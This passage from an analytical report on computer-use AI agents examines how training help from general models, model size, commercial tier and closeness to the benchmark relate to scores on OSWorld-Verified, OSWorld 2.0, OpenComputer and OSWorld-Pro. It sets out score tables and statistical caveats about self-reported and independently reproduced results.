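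| EvoCUA-32B | Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | Models such as Qwen3-VL and OpenCUA helped to make the first examples; general models wrote tasks and judged steps |
| UI-TARS-2 | Seed1.6 | GPT-4o judged answers to browsing tasks |
| Holo3-35B-A3B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Coding agents built practice websites and tasks |

The help mattered most clearly for OpenCUA. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on about 27,000 recordings of screens and actions alone, it completed 4.4% of OSWorld tasks. The full method, with about the same number of recordings, reached 18.5%. The main addition was written reasoning, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for each step based on what the person had done, though other parts of the method also changed. In a narrower test, replacing short reasoning with longer reasoning that reflects on errors raised the score from 11.5% to 15.3%.

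OpenCUA-72B still outscored its teacher, reaching 45.0% on a benchmark where Claude 3.7 Sonnet never exceeded 35.8%. It could do so because people had supplied most of the actions and Claude had only explained them. The recordings from o3 with Jedi may also have helped, since that system scored 51.0%. But OpenCUA-32B, trained without those recordings, came within about a point of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

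H Company only partly discloses its dependence on general models. *Holo3* (2026) describes coding agents that build entire websites from written specifications, invent tasks for them, and write scripts to check the results. H Company doesn't name the models behind those agents. Better coding models should make these practice websites and tasks cheaper and more varied, so progress in coding could raise computer-use scores even if the finished agent programs poorly. The company repeated the approach in *Holotron3* (2026), using NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni as the base model.

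It is less certain how much the general base model matters. EvoCUA's training took Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking to 56.7%, and adding the reported gains to OpenCUA-72B's starting score gives about 55.7%. The Qwen3-VL model ended only about one point ahead, although before training it had scored 17 points higher on MMMU, which tests general image questions. The comparison is imperfect because OpenCUA-72B is more than twice as large and already had extensive interface training.

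EvoCUA-8B and Step-GUI-8B both started from Qwen3-VL-8B, but EvoCUA scored 46.1% and Step-GUI 40.2%. Xue and colleagues attribute the whole difference to their training method, though the difference is 1.6 standard errors and could be due to chance.

As general models improve, they give small specialised models better starting points, better explanations and more practice tasks, so the specialised models' computer-use scores should rise after a delay. This reliance is much weaker support for a link between computer-use scores and general capability at a single date. Sonnet 4.6 was clearly the stronger general model in spring 2026, but a specialised model with a weaker base matched its computer-use score. A capable base was also not enough by itself, since Qwen2.5-VL-72B completed one task in 20 before its interface training.

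### Practice close to the benchmark

Small models may also do well because their training resembles the test. EvoCUA's training tasks used the same file format as OSWorld, ran on Ubuntu, and ended with the same kind of automatic check. Some of the tasks were impossible, as a few in OSWorld are, and the model learned to declare failure on them.

To guard against copying, Xue and colleagues removed tasks whose instructions meant the same as an OSWorld instruction, tasks with identical starting settings in some kinds of software, and tasks whose checks or answers overlapped with OSWorld's. These filters should prevent a model from memorising answers, but it still has the advantage of having practised thousands of similar tasks in similar programs, which a general model may not have done.

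Wang and colleagues measured part of this advantage. They kept OSWorld tasks out of their Ubuntu recordings, but models trained on those recordings still did better on OSWorld than models trained on Windows and macOS recordings. The order reversed on WindowsAgentArena, so familiar layouts and programs evidently help.

Training on other systems also helped. A model trained on 7,000 Ubuntu recordings scored 9.8% on OSWorld. With 10,000 Ubuntu recordings and 17,000 from Windows and macOS, it scored 18.5%. The small increase in Ubuntu data probably explains only some of that gain. After reinforcement learning mostly on browser tasks, UI-TARS-2 rose from 43.0% to 47.5% on OSWorld and from 64.6% to 73.3% on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks. Each of these two gains is within the margin of error, but together they make some transfer likely.

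Most of the evidence for Holo3's wider ability comes from its maker, H Company. The company tested the model on its own set of 486 business tasks, which involved online shops, office software and several programs at once, and reports that Holo3 beat its competitors on the single-application tests. It also trained Holo3 in artificial business environments, so the tasks may have been somewhat similar to the model's training. The company writes that Holo3 "handles known interfaces well" and that learning to operate new, custom software is the next step. A score of 80.4% on OSWorld-Verified may therefore be weaker evidence of wider ability for Holo3 than for a general model. Newer benchmarks with unfamiliar tasks are a better way to test that ability.

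## Results by model size within one family

Holo3 matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 while using about 3 billion parameters per token, but the two models had very different training. Comparing small and large models from one developer better isolates the effect of size. Larger models usually do better on most tests, so if computer use depends on general capability, they should also do better on OSWorld-Verified.

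### Points gained per doubling

Three teams have official scores for both a small and a large version of a model trained for interface work. If the small version has N₁ parameters and scores s₁, and the large one has N₂ and scores s₂, the gain per doubling in size is

(s₂ − s₁) / log₂(N₂/N₁)

OpenCUA-72B is about ten times as large as OpenCUA-7B, a difference of 3.36 doublings. It scored 18.4 points higher, or 5.5 points per doubling. The table shows the same calculation for the other two pairs, using scores from Yutori's copy of the official board.

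| Models | Smaller | Larger | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA 7B and 72B | 26.6% | 45.0% | 18.4 | 5.5 |
| Mano 7B and 72B | 40.1% | 53.9% | 13.8 | 4.1 |
| EvoCUA 8B and 32B | 46.1% | 56.7% | 10.6 | 5.3 |

Each gain is about three to five standard errors, so the larger models were almost certainly better. The differences between the three rates could easily be due to chance. *Mano Technical Report* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a score of 41.6% for the smaller Mano model, which would lower Mano's rate to 3.6.

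EvoCUA is the fairest comparison, because Xue and colleagues applied one method to two sizes of the same general model, Qwen3-VL-Thinking. The Mano comparison is less fair. Zhao and colleagues built the 7B version on UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which already had interface training, so the 72B version must have started from a different model.

OpenCUA's training varied the most between sizes. Its 32B version scored 34.8%. Scores rose by 3.7 points per doubling of parameters up to that size, and by 8.7 points per doubling from there to 72B. But Wang and colleagues trained the 72B version on about 266 billion tokens, compared with 95 billion for the 32B version, and gave it more human recordings as well as the recordings from o3 with Jedi. Some of the ten-point gain from 32B to 72B probably came from the extra data.

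### Size and training compute

Training compute depends on model size and the amount of data, so it adjusts for part of this difference. It is commonly approximated as 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The estimates in the table use this formula and cover only OpenCUA's interface training, not the general training that Alibaba had already done.

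| Model | Training tokens | Approximate operations | OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-7B | 200 billion | 0.8 × 10²² | 26.6% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 95 billion | 1.8 × 10²² | 34.8% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 266 billion | 11.5 × 10²² | 45.0% |

The score rose by 7.3 points per doubling of compute between the first two models and by 3.8 between the last two. By this measure, the gain from the step to 72 billion parameters no longer looks unusually large. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and they were trained on different kinds of data. About 60% of the 7B model's data was general text and images, which may have done little to improve computer use.

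Xue and colleagues varied the amount of training while keeping the model size fixed. They trained an early version of their OpenCUA-72B model on its own successful attempts. Training on 20,000, 226,000 and a million samples raised its score by a total of 2.6, 6.8 and 8.1 points, respectively. Each doubling of the data added about 1.2 points at first and 0.6 later, although the individual steps are within the margin of error.

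Training method can matter more than model size or the amount of training. On the official board, end-to-end models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have best scores ranging from 23.1% to 46.1%, a spread larger than OpenCUA's gain from a tenfold increase in size. ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 27.4%, about the same as the company's earlier UI-TARS-72B-DPO at 27.1%. Mano-7B scored 16.5 points higher than its starting model, a larger difference than the gap between the two Mano sizes.

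### Whether size helped before interface training

Before interface training, the Qwen2.5-VL models with 32 and 72 billion parameters scored 3.9% and 5.0%, a gain of 0.9 points per doubling in size. The OpenCUA models built from them gained 8.7 points per doubling. This suggests that size hardly helped until the models had interface training. A larger model might know more about software and plan better, but be unable to use those abilities until it can operate a screen.

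Gains near zero look small in percentages, so a change in the odds of success is a fairer comparison. The table includes a second pair of scores for Qwen2.5-VL, 5.9% and 8.8%, which Steel.dev lists as Alibaba's own results.

| Models | Points per doubling | Odds multiplied per doubling by |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B and 72B, official scores | 0.9 | 1.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B and 72B, Alibaba's scores | 2.5 | 1.45 |
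| OpenCUA 32B and 72B | 8.7 | 1.44 |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking 8B and 32B | 5.2 | 1.26 |
| EvoCUA 8B and 32B | 5.3 | 1.24 |

With Alibaba's scores, greater model size raised the odds of completing a task by almost the same factor before and after OpenCUA's training. With the official scores, it raised the odds less before training than after, but those scores come from one run per model, with only about 14 and 18 tasks completed. They are consistent with size having no benefit or a substantial one.

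EvoCUA's starting models give a clearer result because their scores were well above zero. Qwen3-VL-Thinking scored 30.6% with 8 billion parameters and 41.0% with 32 billion. EvoCUA's training added 15.5 points to the smaller model and 15.7 to the larger one, so the gap between them hardly changed. The Qwen3-VL models had presumably had more relevant training than Qwen2.5-VL, so this doesn't test models without any interface skill, but it does show that extra interface training doesn't always increase a larger model's advantage.

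The larger untrained Qwen2.5-VL models were also better at choosing individual actions. On the 100 held-out tasks that Wang and colleagues used to compare single actions, the 7B, 32B and 72B versions chose acceptable ones 48.0%, 64.8% and 67.0% of the time. If one mistake ruined a task, the models would complete about 0.1%, 1.3% and 1.8% of ten-step tasks at these rates. A model can therefore get better at choosing single actions with almost no change in its OSWorld score.

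Most of the improvement came from mouse actions, which the 7B model got right 50.7% of the time and the 72B model 67.2%. The larger model also correctly ended tasks 50.5% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the 7B model, but these decisions are a small share of all actions. After interface training, the gap in overall action accuracy between the 7B and 32B models fell from 17 points to four, because the smaller model improved more. The two OpenCUA models were trained differently, but training seems to have made up for much of the difference in size on single actions.

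These results suggest that size helped both before and after interface training, not only after, and that the Qwen2.5-VL scores were too close to zero to show the effect.

### Where the larger models did better

Larger OpenCUA models gained more from extra steps. Raising the step limit from 15 to 100 added 2.3 points to the 7B model's score, 5.1 to the 32B model's and 6.0 to the 72B model's. A short step limit would therefore understate the benefit of model size.

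*SCALECUA* (2026) breaks down the scores of the two larger models by type of task, at 50 steps.

| Type of task | OpenCUA-32B | OpenCUA-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Office documents | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Browser, email and video | 41.0% | 53.8% |
| Image and code editors | 65.3% | 75.5% |
| Several applications | 14.6% | 22.3% |
| Operating system | 60.9% | 45.8% |

The operating-system result means little because the two models differed by only about three tasks. In each of the other four groups, the larger model's odds of success were 1.6 to 1.8 times the smaller model's. The larger model's advantage was no greater on work across several applications than elsewhere, although such work should need the most planning.

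Click accuracy probably doesn't explain most of the difference. On the grounding test OSWorld-G, the 32B model scored 59.6% and the 72B model 59.2%. The larger model scored higher on ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses professional software (60.8% to 55.3%), so it may have had some advantage with small targets.

### Size and general ability in the Qwen models

The odds of success on OSWorld-Verified were 1.6 times as high for the 32B version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Thinking as for the 8B version. On the five general image benchmarks that Xue and colleagues used, the odds were 1.25 to 1.4 times as high. The 95% interval for the OSWorld-Verified ratio is about 1.2 to 2.1, so computer use improved with size about as much as the other abilities, or somewhat more.

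The family's largest model scored slightly below the 32B model on OSWorld, although it has 235 billion parameters, of which it uses only 22 billion for each token. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives it 38.1% with thinking turned on. Its general image scores were also close to the 32B model's, 2.5 points higher on MMMU and 0.7 lower on MMStar. Turning thinking off lowered its OSWorld score to 31.6%, a larger change than doubling the model's size produced in most of the other comparisons.

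The newer Qwen3.5 family covers a wider range of sizes. The scores below come from Qwen for the two smallest models, the model card on Hugging Face for the middle three, and Alibaba Cloud for the largest. A dash means no comparable figure is available.

| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | OSWorld-Verified | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | All | 35.6% | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | All | 41.8% | – |
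| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | All | 56.2% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 54.5% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 10 billion | 58.0% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 17 billion | 62.2% | 88.4% |

Among the three models that use all their parameters for each token, computer-use scores rose 7.5 points per doubling of size. Among the other three, scores rose 2.2 points per doubling of total parameters, or 3.1 per doubling of the parameters used for each token. A single figure for the effect of size would therefore be misleading even within this family.

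The four largest models rank in the same order on OSWorld-Verified and GPQA. This would happen by chance one time in 24, and neighbouring scores are close, but in the early 2026 comparison between companies the two rankings were nearly opposite. Models within a family probably share most of their interface training, so general ability accounts for more of the difference in their scores.

Interface training can still outweigh a large difference in size. Holo3 scored about 26 points higher than its base model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. That is almost the whole gap between the 4B model and the 397B model, which is about a hundred times as large.

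Alibaba measured the Qwen3.5 scores itself, and at least one may be hard to reproduce. In *Question about OSWorld-Verified evaluation settings for Qwen3.5-9B*, users report a large gap between the 9B model's published score and their own result. Their setup may have caused the gap, but a lower score for the 9B model would change the estimated effect of size.

### Differences between commercial tiers

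Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of their models, but they sell cheaper and more expensive versions that probably differ in size. Computer-use scores differ less than coding scores between some of these versions, and far more between others.

The scores of Claude's model tiers have moved closer together. In Steel.dev's list, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 50.7% and the more expensive Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.4%, a gap of 10.7 points. By mid-2026, Sonnet 5 was at 81.2%, Opus 4.8 at 83.4% and Fable 5 at 85.0%, a range of 3.8 points across three price levels. GPT-5.3-Codex gained more than twice that much from sharper screenshots.

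Coding separated the same three Claude models much more clearly than computer use did. Fable 5's odds of success were about 2.3 times those of Sonnet 5 on SWE-bench Pro but only 1.3 times on OSWorld-Verified. If 10% of the OSWorld tasks are impossible to pass, the OSWorld ratio rises to 1.8, so such tasks could account for much of the difference between the two benchmarks.

Xiaomi's two models were closer still, at 80.8% for MiMo-V2.6-Flash and 82.0% for the Pro version. The gap is less than half a standard error.

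OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* gives a fuller comparison, with every model at its highest available reasoning setting. Toolathlon tests long tasks that require many software tools.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Toolathlon | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 57.7% | 75.1% | 54.6% | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 72.1% | 54.4% | 60.0% | 42.9% | 88.0% |
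| GPT-5.4 nano | 39.0% | 52.4% | 46.3% | 35.5% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 42.0% | 45.7% | 38.2% | 26.9% | 81.6% |

GPT-5.4 mini scored only 2.9 points below the full model on OSWorld-Verified, about the same as its gap on SWE-bench Pro and much less than its 15-point gap on command-line tasks. Nano scored another 33 points below mini on OSWorld-Verified but only two points below it on SWE-bench Pro. A ceiling effect can't explain this pattern, since all three scores are well below 90%.

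Nano also beat the older GPT-5 mini on all four of the other benchmarks, but scored three points lower on computer use. That difference is within the margin of error, but nano would have scored higher if it had improved on GPT-5 mini as much in computer use as it did in coding. OpenAI may have trained nano less on interfaces, or a very small model may lose more of its ability to read screens than to write code. Either way, a buyer who chose nano for its coding score would get an agent that completes little more than half as many desktop tasks as the newer mini.

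## Results on longer and unfamiliar computer tasks

Developers had two years to train models on tasks like those in OSWorld, so high scores may partly reflect familiarity. Benchmarks released in 2026 test this with longer workflows and unfamiliar software. If models mainly learned to do short jobs in a few Ubuntu programs, their scores should fall sharply on these benchmarks. If general capability matters more, models should rank on the new tasks much as they do on general indices.

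### A workflow in OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes 108 workflows, including an expense claim. For this claim, the agent reads a guideline for the account codes, finds receipts in an email inbox, matches them to bank charges and copies personal details from an earlier report. A new email may arrive while the agent is working and change what it should claim. If evidence is missing, the agent should ask the user, who is simulated by another AI model. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per workflow, compared with about 30 per task on the first OSWorld. XLANG Lab hosts the benchmark's 31 websites itself, so outside redesigns can't break the tasks.

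Each workflow has about 27 checkpoints, so full completion (the strict score) is much harder than partial credit. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% on full completion and 54.8% on partial credit. Epoch AI charts full completion and Steel.dev ranks by partial credit, so the same run can appear 34 points higher on Steel.dev.

The two measures also show that Opus 4.8 performed unevenly. If it had passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with the same probability, it would have needed a probability of about 94% to finish 20.6% of workflows, and its partial score would also have been about 94%. It must instead have done very well on some workflows and badly on others.

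Length explains part of this. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of the workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. But even among workflows that take a person under half an hour, 44% were hard for agents and only 11% were easy. In one of the hard ones, a pop-up keeps moving around a booking page. A person can follow it with the mouse, but by the time an agent clicks the close button, the pop-up has moved.

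XLANG Lab found that agents usually handled individual clicks and commands well. They failed because they forgot instructions, overlooked messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check their work. These look more like weaknesses in general ability than in interface skill, though developers could also train agents to avoid them.

### The order at launch

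XLANG Lab tested seven models for the June 2026 release, with up to 500 steps per workflow. The first three in the table could perform several actions per step.

| Model | Full completion | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% |
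| Qwen3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% |

GPT-5.5 finished 13% of the workflows whether it was allowed 150, 300 or 500 steps, and it used far fewer output tokens than the Opus models. Opus 4.8's lead of 7.6 points is only 1.5 standard errors, because 108 tasks are a small sample.

The two models scored similarly on general measures. Opus 4.8 led by one point on the Intelligence Index, 56 to 55. These sources give no ECI for Opus 4.8, but Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* describes the stronger Claude Fable 5's ECI lead over GPT-5.5 as narrow. Opus 4.8 was therefore probably not far ahead of GPT-5.5 on the ECI, and may have been behind.

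Coding benchmarks ranked Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 differently. gentic.news lists Opus 4.8 first on SWE-bench Pro, with 69.2%, while GPT-5.5 led by 4.5 points on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.1. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports scores of 42.5% for Opus 4.8 and 38.4% for GPT-5.5 on APEX-Agents, a test of professional work across several applications. That difference is within the margin of error. A forecaster could have predicted from these results that the two models would be close on OSWorld 2.0, but not which would lead.

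General capability predicts computer-use scores much better across a wider range of models. The table shows the general and OSWorld-Verified scores from mid-2026 alongside partial scores on OSWorld 2.0, most of them from Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026).

| Model | Intelligence Index | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 85.0% | 66.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | 83.4% | 54.8% |
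| GPT-5.5 | 55 | 78.7% | 49.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 80.7% | 47.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | 72.6% | 45.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 44 | 75.2% | 22.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43 | 73.1% | 22.1% |

The rank correlation with the general index is 0.79 for OSWorld-Verified and 0.99 for OSWorld 2.0. Without the two Claude models, the correlation falls to 0.41 for OSWorld-Verified but only to 0.97 for OSWorld 2.0. MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.6 slightly outscored Luna on the short tasks but earned less than half as much partial credit on the long ones, which is consistent with their lower general scores.

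Seven models are a small sample, and the models' makers supplied some of the scores. MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.6 took only one action per step. This probably lowered their scores, since allowing several actions raised Opus 4.8's partial score by 5.5 points, but it is unlikely to explain a 23-point gap. These results are the clearest sign that general capability predicts computer-use scores better on tasks that developers have had less time to train for.

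### Scores since the launch

Scores rose quickly over the following months. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the benchmark, lists both measures for several newer models on its *OSWorld 2.0* page. The table combines these scores with results reported by the models' makers.

| System | Partial credit | Full completion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 62.0% | 26.9% | Snorkel AI |
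| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Navigator n2 | 65.2% | Not published | Yutori |
| Claude Opus 5, lower result | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 69.6% | 39.3% | Snorkel AI |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.5% | Not published | OpenAI, offline tasks only |
| Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular |
| Claude Opus 5, higher result | 77.7% | 44.3% | Snorkel AI |

The headline figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, Navigator n2 and Sai are partial-credit scores, so they can't be compared with Opus 4.8's 20.6% at launch, which measured full completion. The choice of measure can also change the ranking. Sai scored higher than Opus 5's lower result on partial credit but completed fewer workflows.

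Snorkel AI lists two results for Opus 5 at maximum effort, 13 points apart on full completion, without explaining the difference. Steel.dev notes that the benchmark's June and August releases differ in tasks and grading, so the two results may come from different releases. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) similarly leaves some results out of its main table because both the task files and the harness had changed.

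MiniMax improved especially fast. Its M3 model finished 4.6% of the workflows in June, and M3.1 Flash later finished 26.9%. Developers had presumably begun training for this kind of work, so the close link between scores and general capability at launch may not last.

Near-perfect scores on other benchmarks don't guarantee a near-perfect score on OSWorld 2.0. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. Its partial score on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0 was 72.6%.

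### The same models on short and long tasks

Aggarwal and colleagues ran several models on representative subsets of both benchmarks (50 tasks from OSWorld and 52 from OSWorld 2.0), using the same virtual machines. Both scores include partial credit. The last column gives a partial score from the model's maker or, for MiniMax M3, from XLANG Lab.

| Model and reasoning effort | OSWorld | OSWorld 2.0 | OSWorld 2.0 score published elsewhere |
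|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 91.6% | 76.9% | 72.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 91.6% | 59.9% | 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6% | 52.1% | 70.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, extra high | 77.6% | 32.2% | 66.9% |
| Kimi K3, maximum | 89.6% | 28.5% | 58.3% |
| MiniMax M3, thinking on | 69.6% | 4.1% | 22.3% |

Kimi K3 trailed GPT-6 Astra by two points on the short tasks but by 48 points on the long ones. A score near 90% on OSWorld is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will handle an hour of work.

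Kimi K3, Muse Spark 1.3 and MiniMax M3 also scored far lower here than in the published results, while GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored slightly higher. Aggarwal and colleagues used public versions of each agent, which may manage a long history of screenshots less well than the makers' own software. An agent that loses early information over hundreds of steps can fail even if the underlying model could have done the work. Some of the apparent differences in ability on long tasks therefore probably come from the harness.

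### Scores on OpenComputer

In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to create 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop programs. They first had an agent write software to inspect each program's state, then created tasks that this software could check. On a sample of 120 attempts, the software's verdicts matched people's on 113, compared with 95 for an AI judge that read the agent's record and looked at screenshots.

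The table compares each model's success rate with its published OSWorld-Verified score. The last column shows how much harder the new tasks were for that model. If each new task were like k OSWorld tasks in a row, a model with an OSWorld score of s would complete a fraction sᵏ of the new tasks.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OpenComputer | Average partial credit | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 68.3% | 88.4% | 1.3 |
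| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | 64.4% | 76.6% | 1.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 58.8% | 70.7% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 56.2% | 32.3% | 59.4% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 16.4% | 37.0% | – |
| EvoCUA-8B | 46.1% | 10.9% | 38.1% | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.8% | 7.8% | 31.7% | 2.9 |
| GUI-OWL-1.5-8B | 52.3% | 5.7% | 27.8% | 4.4 |

k is much higher for the small models. If the new tasks differed only in being longer, k would be about the same for every model. With GPT-5.4's k, GUI-OWL-1.5-8B would have completed about 42% of the tasks, but it completed 5.7%. The small models evidently lacked something that OSWorld had not tested much.

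Specialised training isn't the only explanation for the lower scores, because Qwen3.5-9B, a general model of similar size, fell just as steeply as the specialised EvoCUA-8B. EvoCUA-8B also kept a small, statistically significant lead over Qwen3.5-9B. GUI-OWL-1.5-8B, another specialised model, is a better example of training that failed to transfer, because it led Qwen3.5-9B by 10.5 points on OSWorld-Verified but finished behind it on OpenComputer.

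Gemini 3 Flash's result is hard to use because Wei and colleagues asked the model to give its actions in a format designed for Qwen models. The Decoder had reported a score of 65.1% for it on OSWorld-Verified.

### Clicking and planning in OSWorld-Pro

A final score can't show whether an agent clicked in the wrong place or had the wrong plan. For more detail, *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals that an agent must complete in order. People labelled each step of some sample runs. An AI judge, which agreed with them on 94% of subgoals, then graded the tested models. An agent passes a task if it completes every achievable subgoal.

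The benchmark also tests agents on unfamiliar software, with one group of tasks that uses rarely tested programs and another that runs on versions of Linux and desktop layouts that differ from OSWorld's standard Ubuntu. The table shows some of the results. The click column gives the share of clicking steps that moved the agent closer to its subgoal.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld-Pro | Rare programs | Other Linux desktops | Useful clicks |
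|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | 77.7% | 78.6% | 68.4% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | 75.7% | 81.2% | 74.7% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.6% | 74.4% | 74.4% | 74.7% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 59.0% | 65.8% | 48.1% | 83.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 84.8% | 39.3% | 46.2% | 24.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | – | 32.1% | 43.6% | 12.7% | 82.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | 28.9% | 40.2% | 10.1% | 39.0% |
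| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.0% | 16.7% | 32.5% | 1.3% | 29.6% |

The open models did much worse on unfamiliar desktops than on familiar ones, while Luna did equally well on both. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers rarely train on the unfamiliar desktops because so few businesses use them. If so, the OpenAI and Claude models generalized to new layouts much better than the open models did. However, outsiders don't know what those models' training data included.

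Clicking no longer seems to limit the best models much. From Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, useful clicks rose from 86.3% to 92.5% and useful drags from 41.0% to 74.3%, but the share of tasks completed rose by only one percentage point. Qwen3.8-27B's clicks were useful almost as often as Luna's, yet it completed 55% of its feasible subgoals and Luna completed 93%. Its main problem must have been something other than clicking, such as choosing the wrong steps or stopping too early. *Agent S2* (2025) found that planning failures had already become more common than clicking failures in its agent, unlike in the first OSWorld study.

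MiniMax M3 and Kimi K3 apparently still had trouble with clicks. MiniMax M3, for example, sometimes missed the button when trying to close a window. But the results may make both models' clicking look worse than it is. The measure counts every step, so an agent that repeats one bad click 60 times adds 60 failures, and the harness may not have suited these two models. A model that missed most of its clicks would also be very unlikely to score 75% or more on OSWorld-Verified.

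General capability predicts OSWorld-Pro scores only roughly. Luna scored 74.4%, almost the same as the larger GPT-5.6 Sol at 74.8%, although Sol is the stronger general model. The Claude models and the three GPT-5.6 models all scored between 70.8% and 77.7%, a range of about two standard errors. Among the lower-scoring models, training seems to matter more than size. Qwen3.8-27B completed three times as many tasks as Qwen3.6-27B, its predecessor of the same size. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, scored 16 points lower than a Qwen model with 125 billion.

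### Navigator n2

The strongest evidence that a small model can perform well on long tasks comes from Yutori's *Navigator n2* (2026), which introduces a 27-billion-parameter model. The model scored 85.3% on OSWorld-Verified and 65.2% partial credit on OSWorld 2.0. The second score is one point below Claude Fable 5's and about 16 points above GPT-5.5's. The model cost $1.46 per workflow, while Simular puts the cost of Claude Opus 5 at $23.70.

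Navigator n2 also beat GPT-5.5 on three other new benchmarks in Yutori's comparison. It led by 37.5 points on MyPCBench, which tests work with a user's own accounts and history, by 16.4 on MacAgentBench, and by 20.4 on WeaveBench, which mixes clicking with commands and code. Its lead on OSWorld-Verified was only 6.6 points. If Navigator n2 had merely learned OSWorld's tasks, it should have lost its lead on the other benchmarks.

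These scores don't show that OSWorld practice carried over, though, because Yutori trained the model for long tasks too. It generated more than 10,000 tasks across hundreds of programs, with automatic checks and imitation applications. Training focused on many of the abilities that OSWorld 2.0 tests: planning over hundreds of steps, choosing between the screen and the command line, and condensing the agent's history. After each round, Yutori studied the model's failures and made new tasks to address them.

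Yutori's scores are all self-reported. When Aggarwal and colleagues ran Navigator n2 on their 50 OSWorld tasks with Yutori's published instructions, it scored between 67.6% and 79.6% across four reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 91.6% on the same tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues did not test Navigator n2 on OSWorld 2.0, and Yutori has not published the model's full completion rate on that benchmark, so Navigator n2 could be passing many checkpoints but completing few workflows.

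*CUA-Master* (2026) describes a specialised model the same size as Navigator n2, with 27 billion parameters. It scored 80.2% on OSWorld-Verified, five points below Navigator n2, but only 36.9% on OSWorld 2.0. The second figure is presumably partial credit, since finishing 36.9% of workflows would put the model level with Opus 5 at high effort. If both makers' results are right, training made a difference of 28 points on the long tasks, compared with five on the short ones.

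CUA-Master's training did help on other operating systems. The table compares CUA-Master with Qwen3.5-27B, the general model it apparently started from, and with a newer general model from the same family.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-27B | CUA-Master-27B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WindowsAgentArena | 40.7% | 56.2% | 54.4% |
| macOSWorld | 30.4% | 43.0% | 39.2% |
| MacAgentBench | 44.3% | 59.9% | 56.6% |

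CUA-Master scored 13 to 16 points higher than Qwen3.5-27B on the three other systems, compared with 24 points higher on OSWorld-Verified, so between half and two-thirds of the improvement carried over. The newer general model came within four points of CUA-Master on all three, so waiting for a better general model would have brought most of the benefit. But Alibaba may also have trained that model more on interfaces.

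These results favour partial transfer, in which interface training helps beyond the tasks it covers but helps less as tasks get longer and the software less familiar. Some small models keep little of the benefit. Navigator n2's results suggest that small size itself isn't the obstacle if the training includes long and varied work. An independent run on OSWorld 2.0 that reported full completion would make this case much stronger.

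### Whether long tasks mainly test coding

An agent that edits a file with a script may never need to click on anything. If agents do most long workflows this way, OSWorld 2.0 scores would depend more on coding ability than on interface skill. Their close match with general indices would then be less surprising, because those indices include coding.

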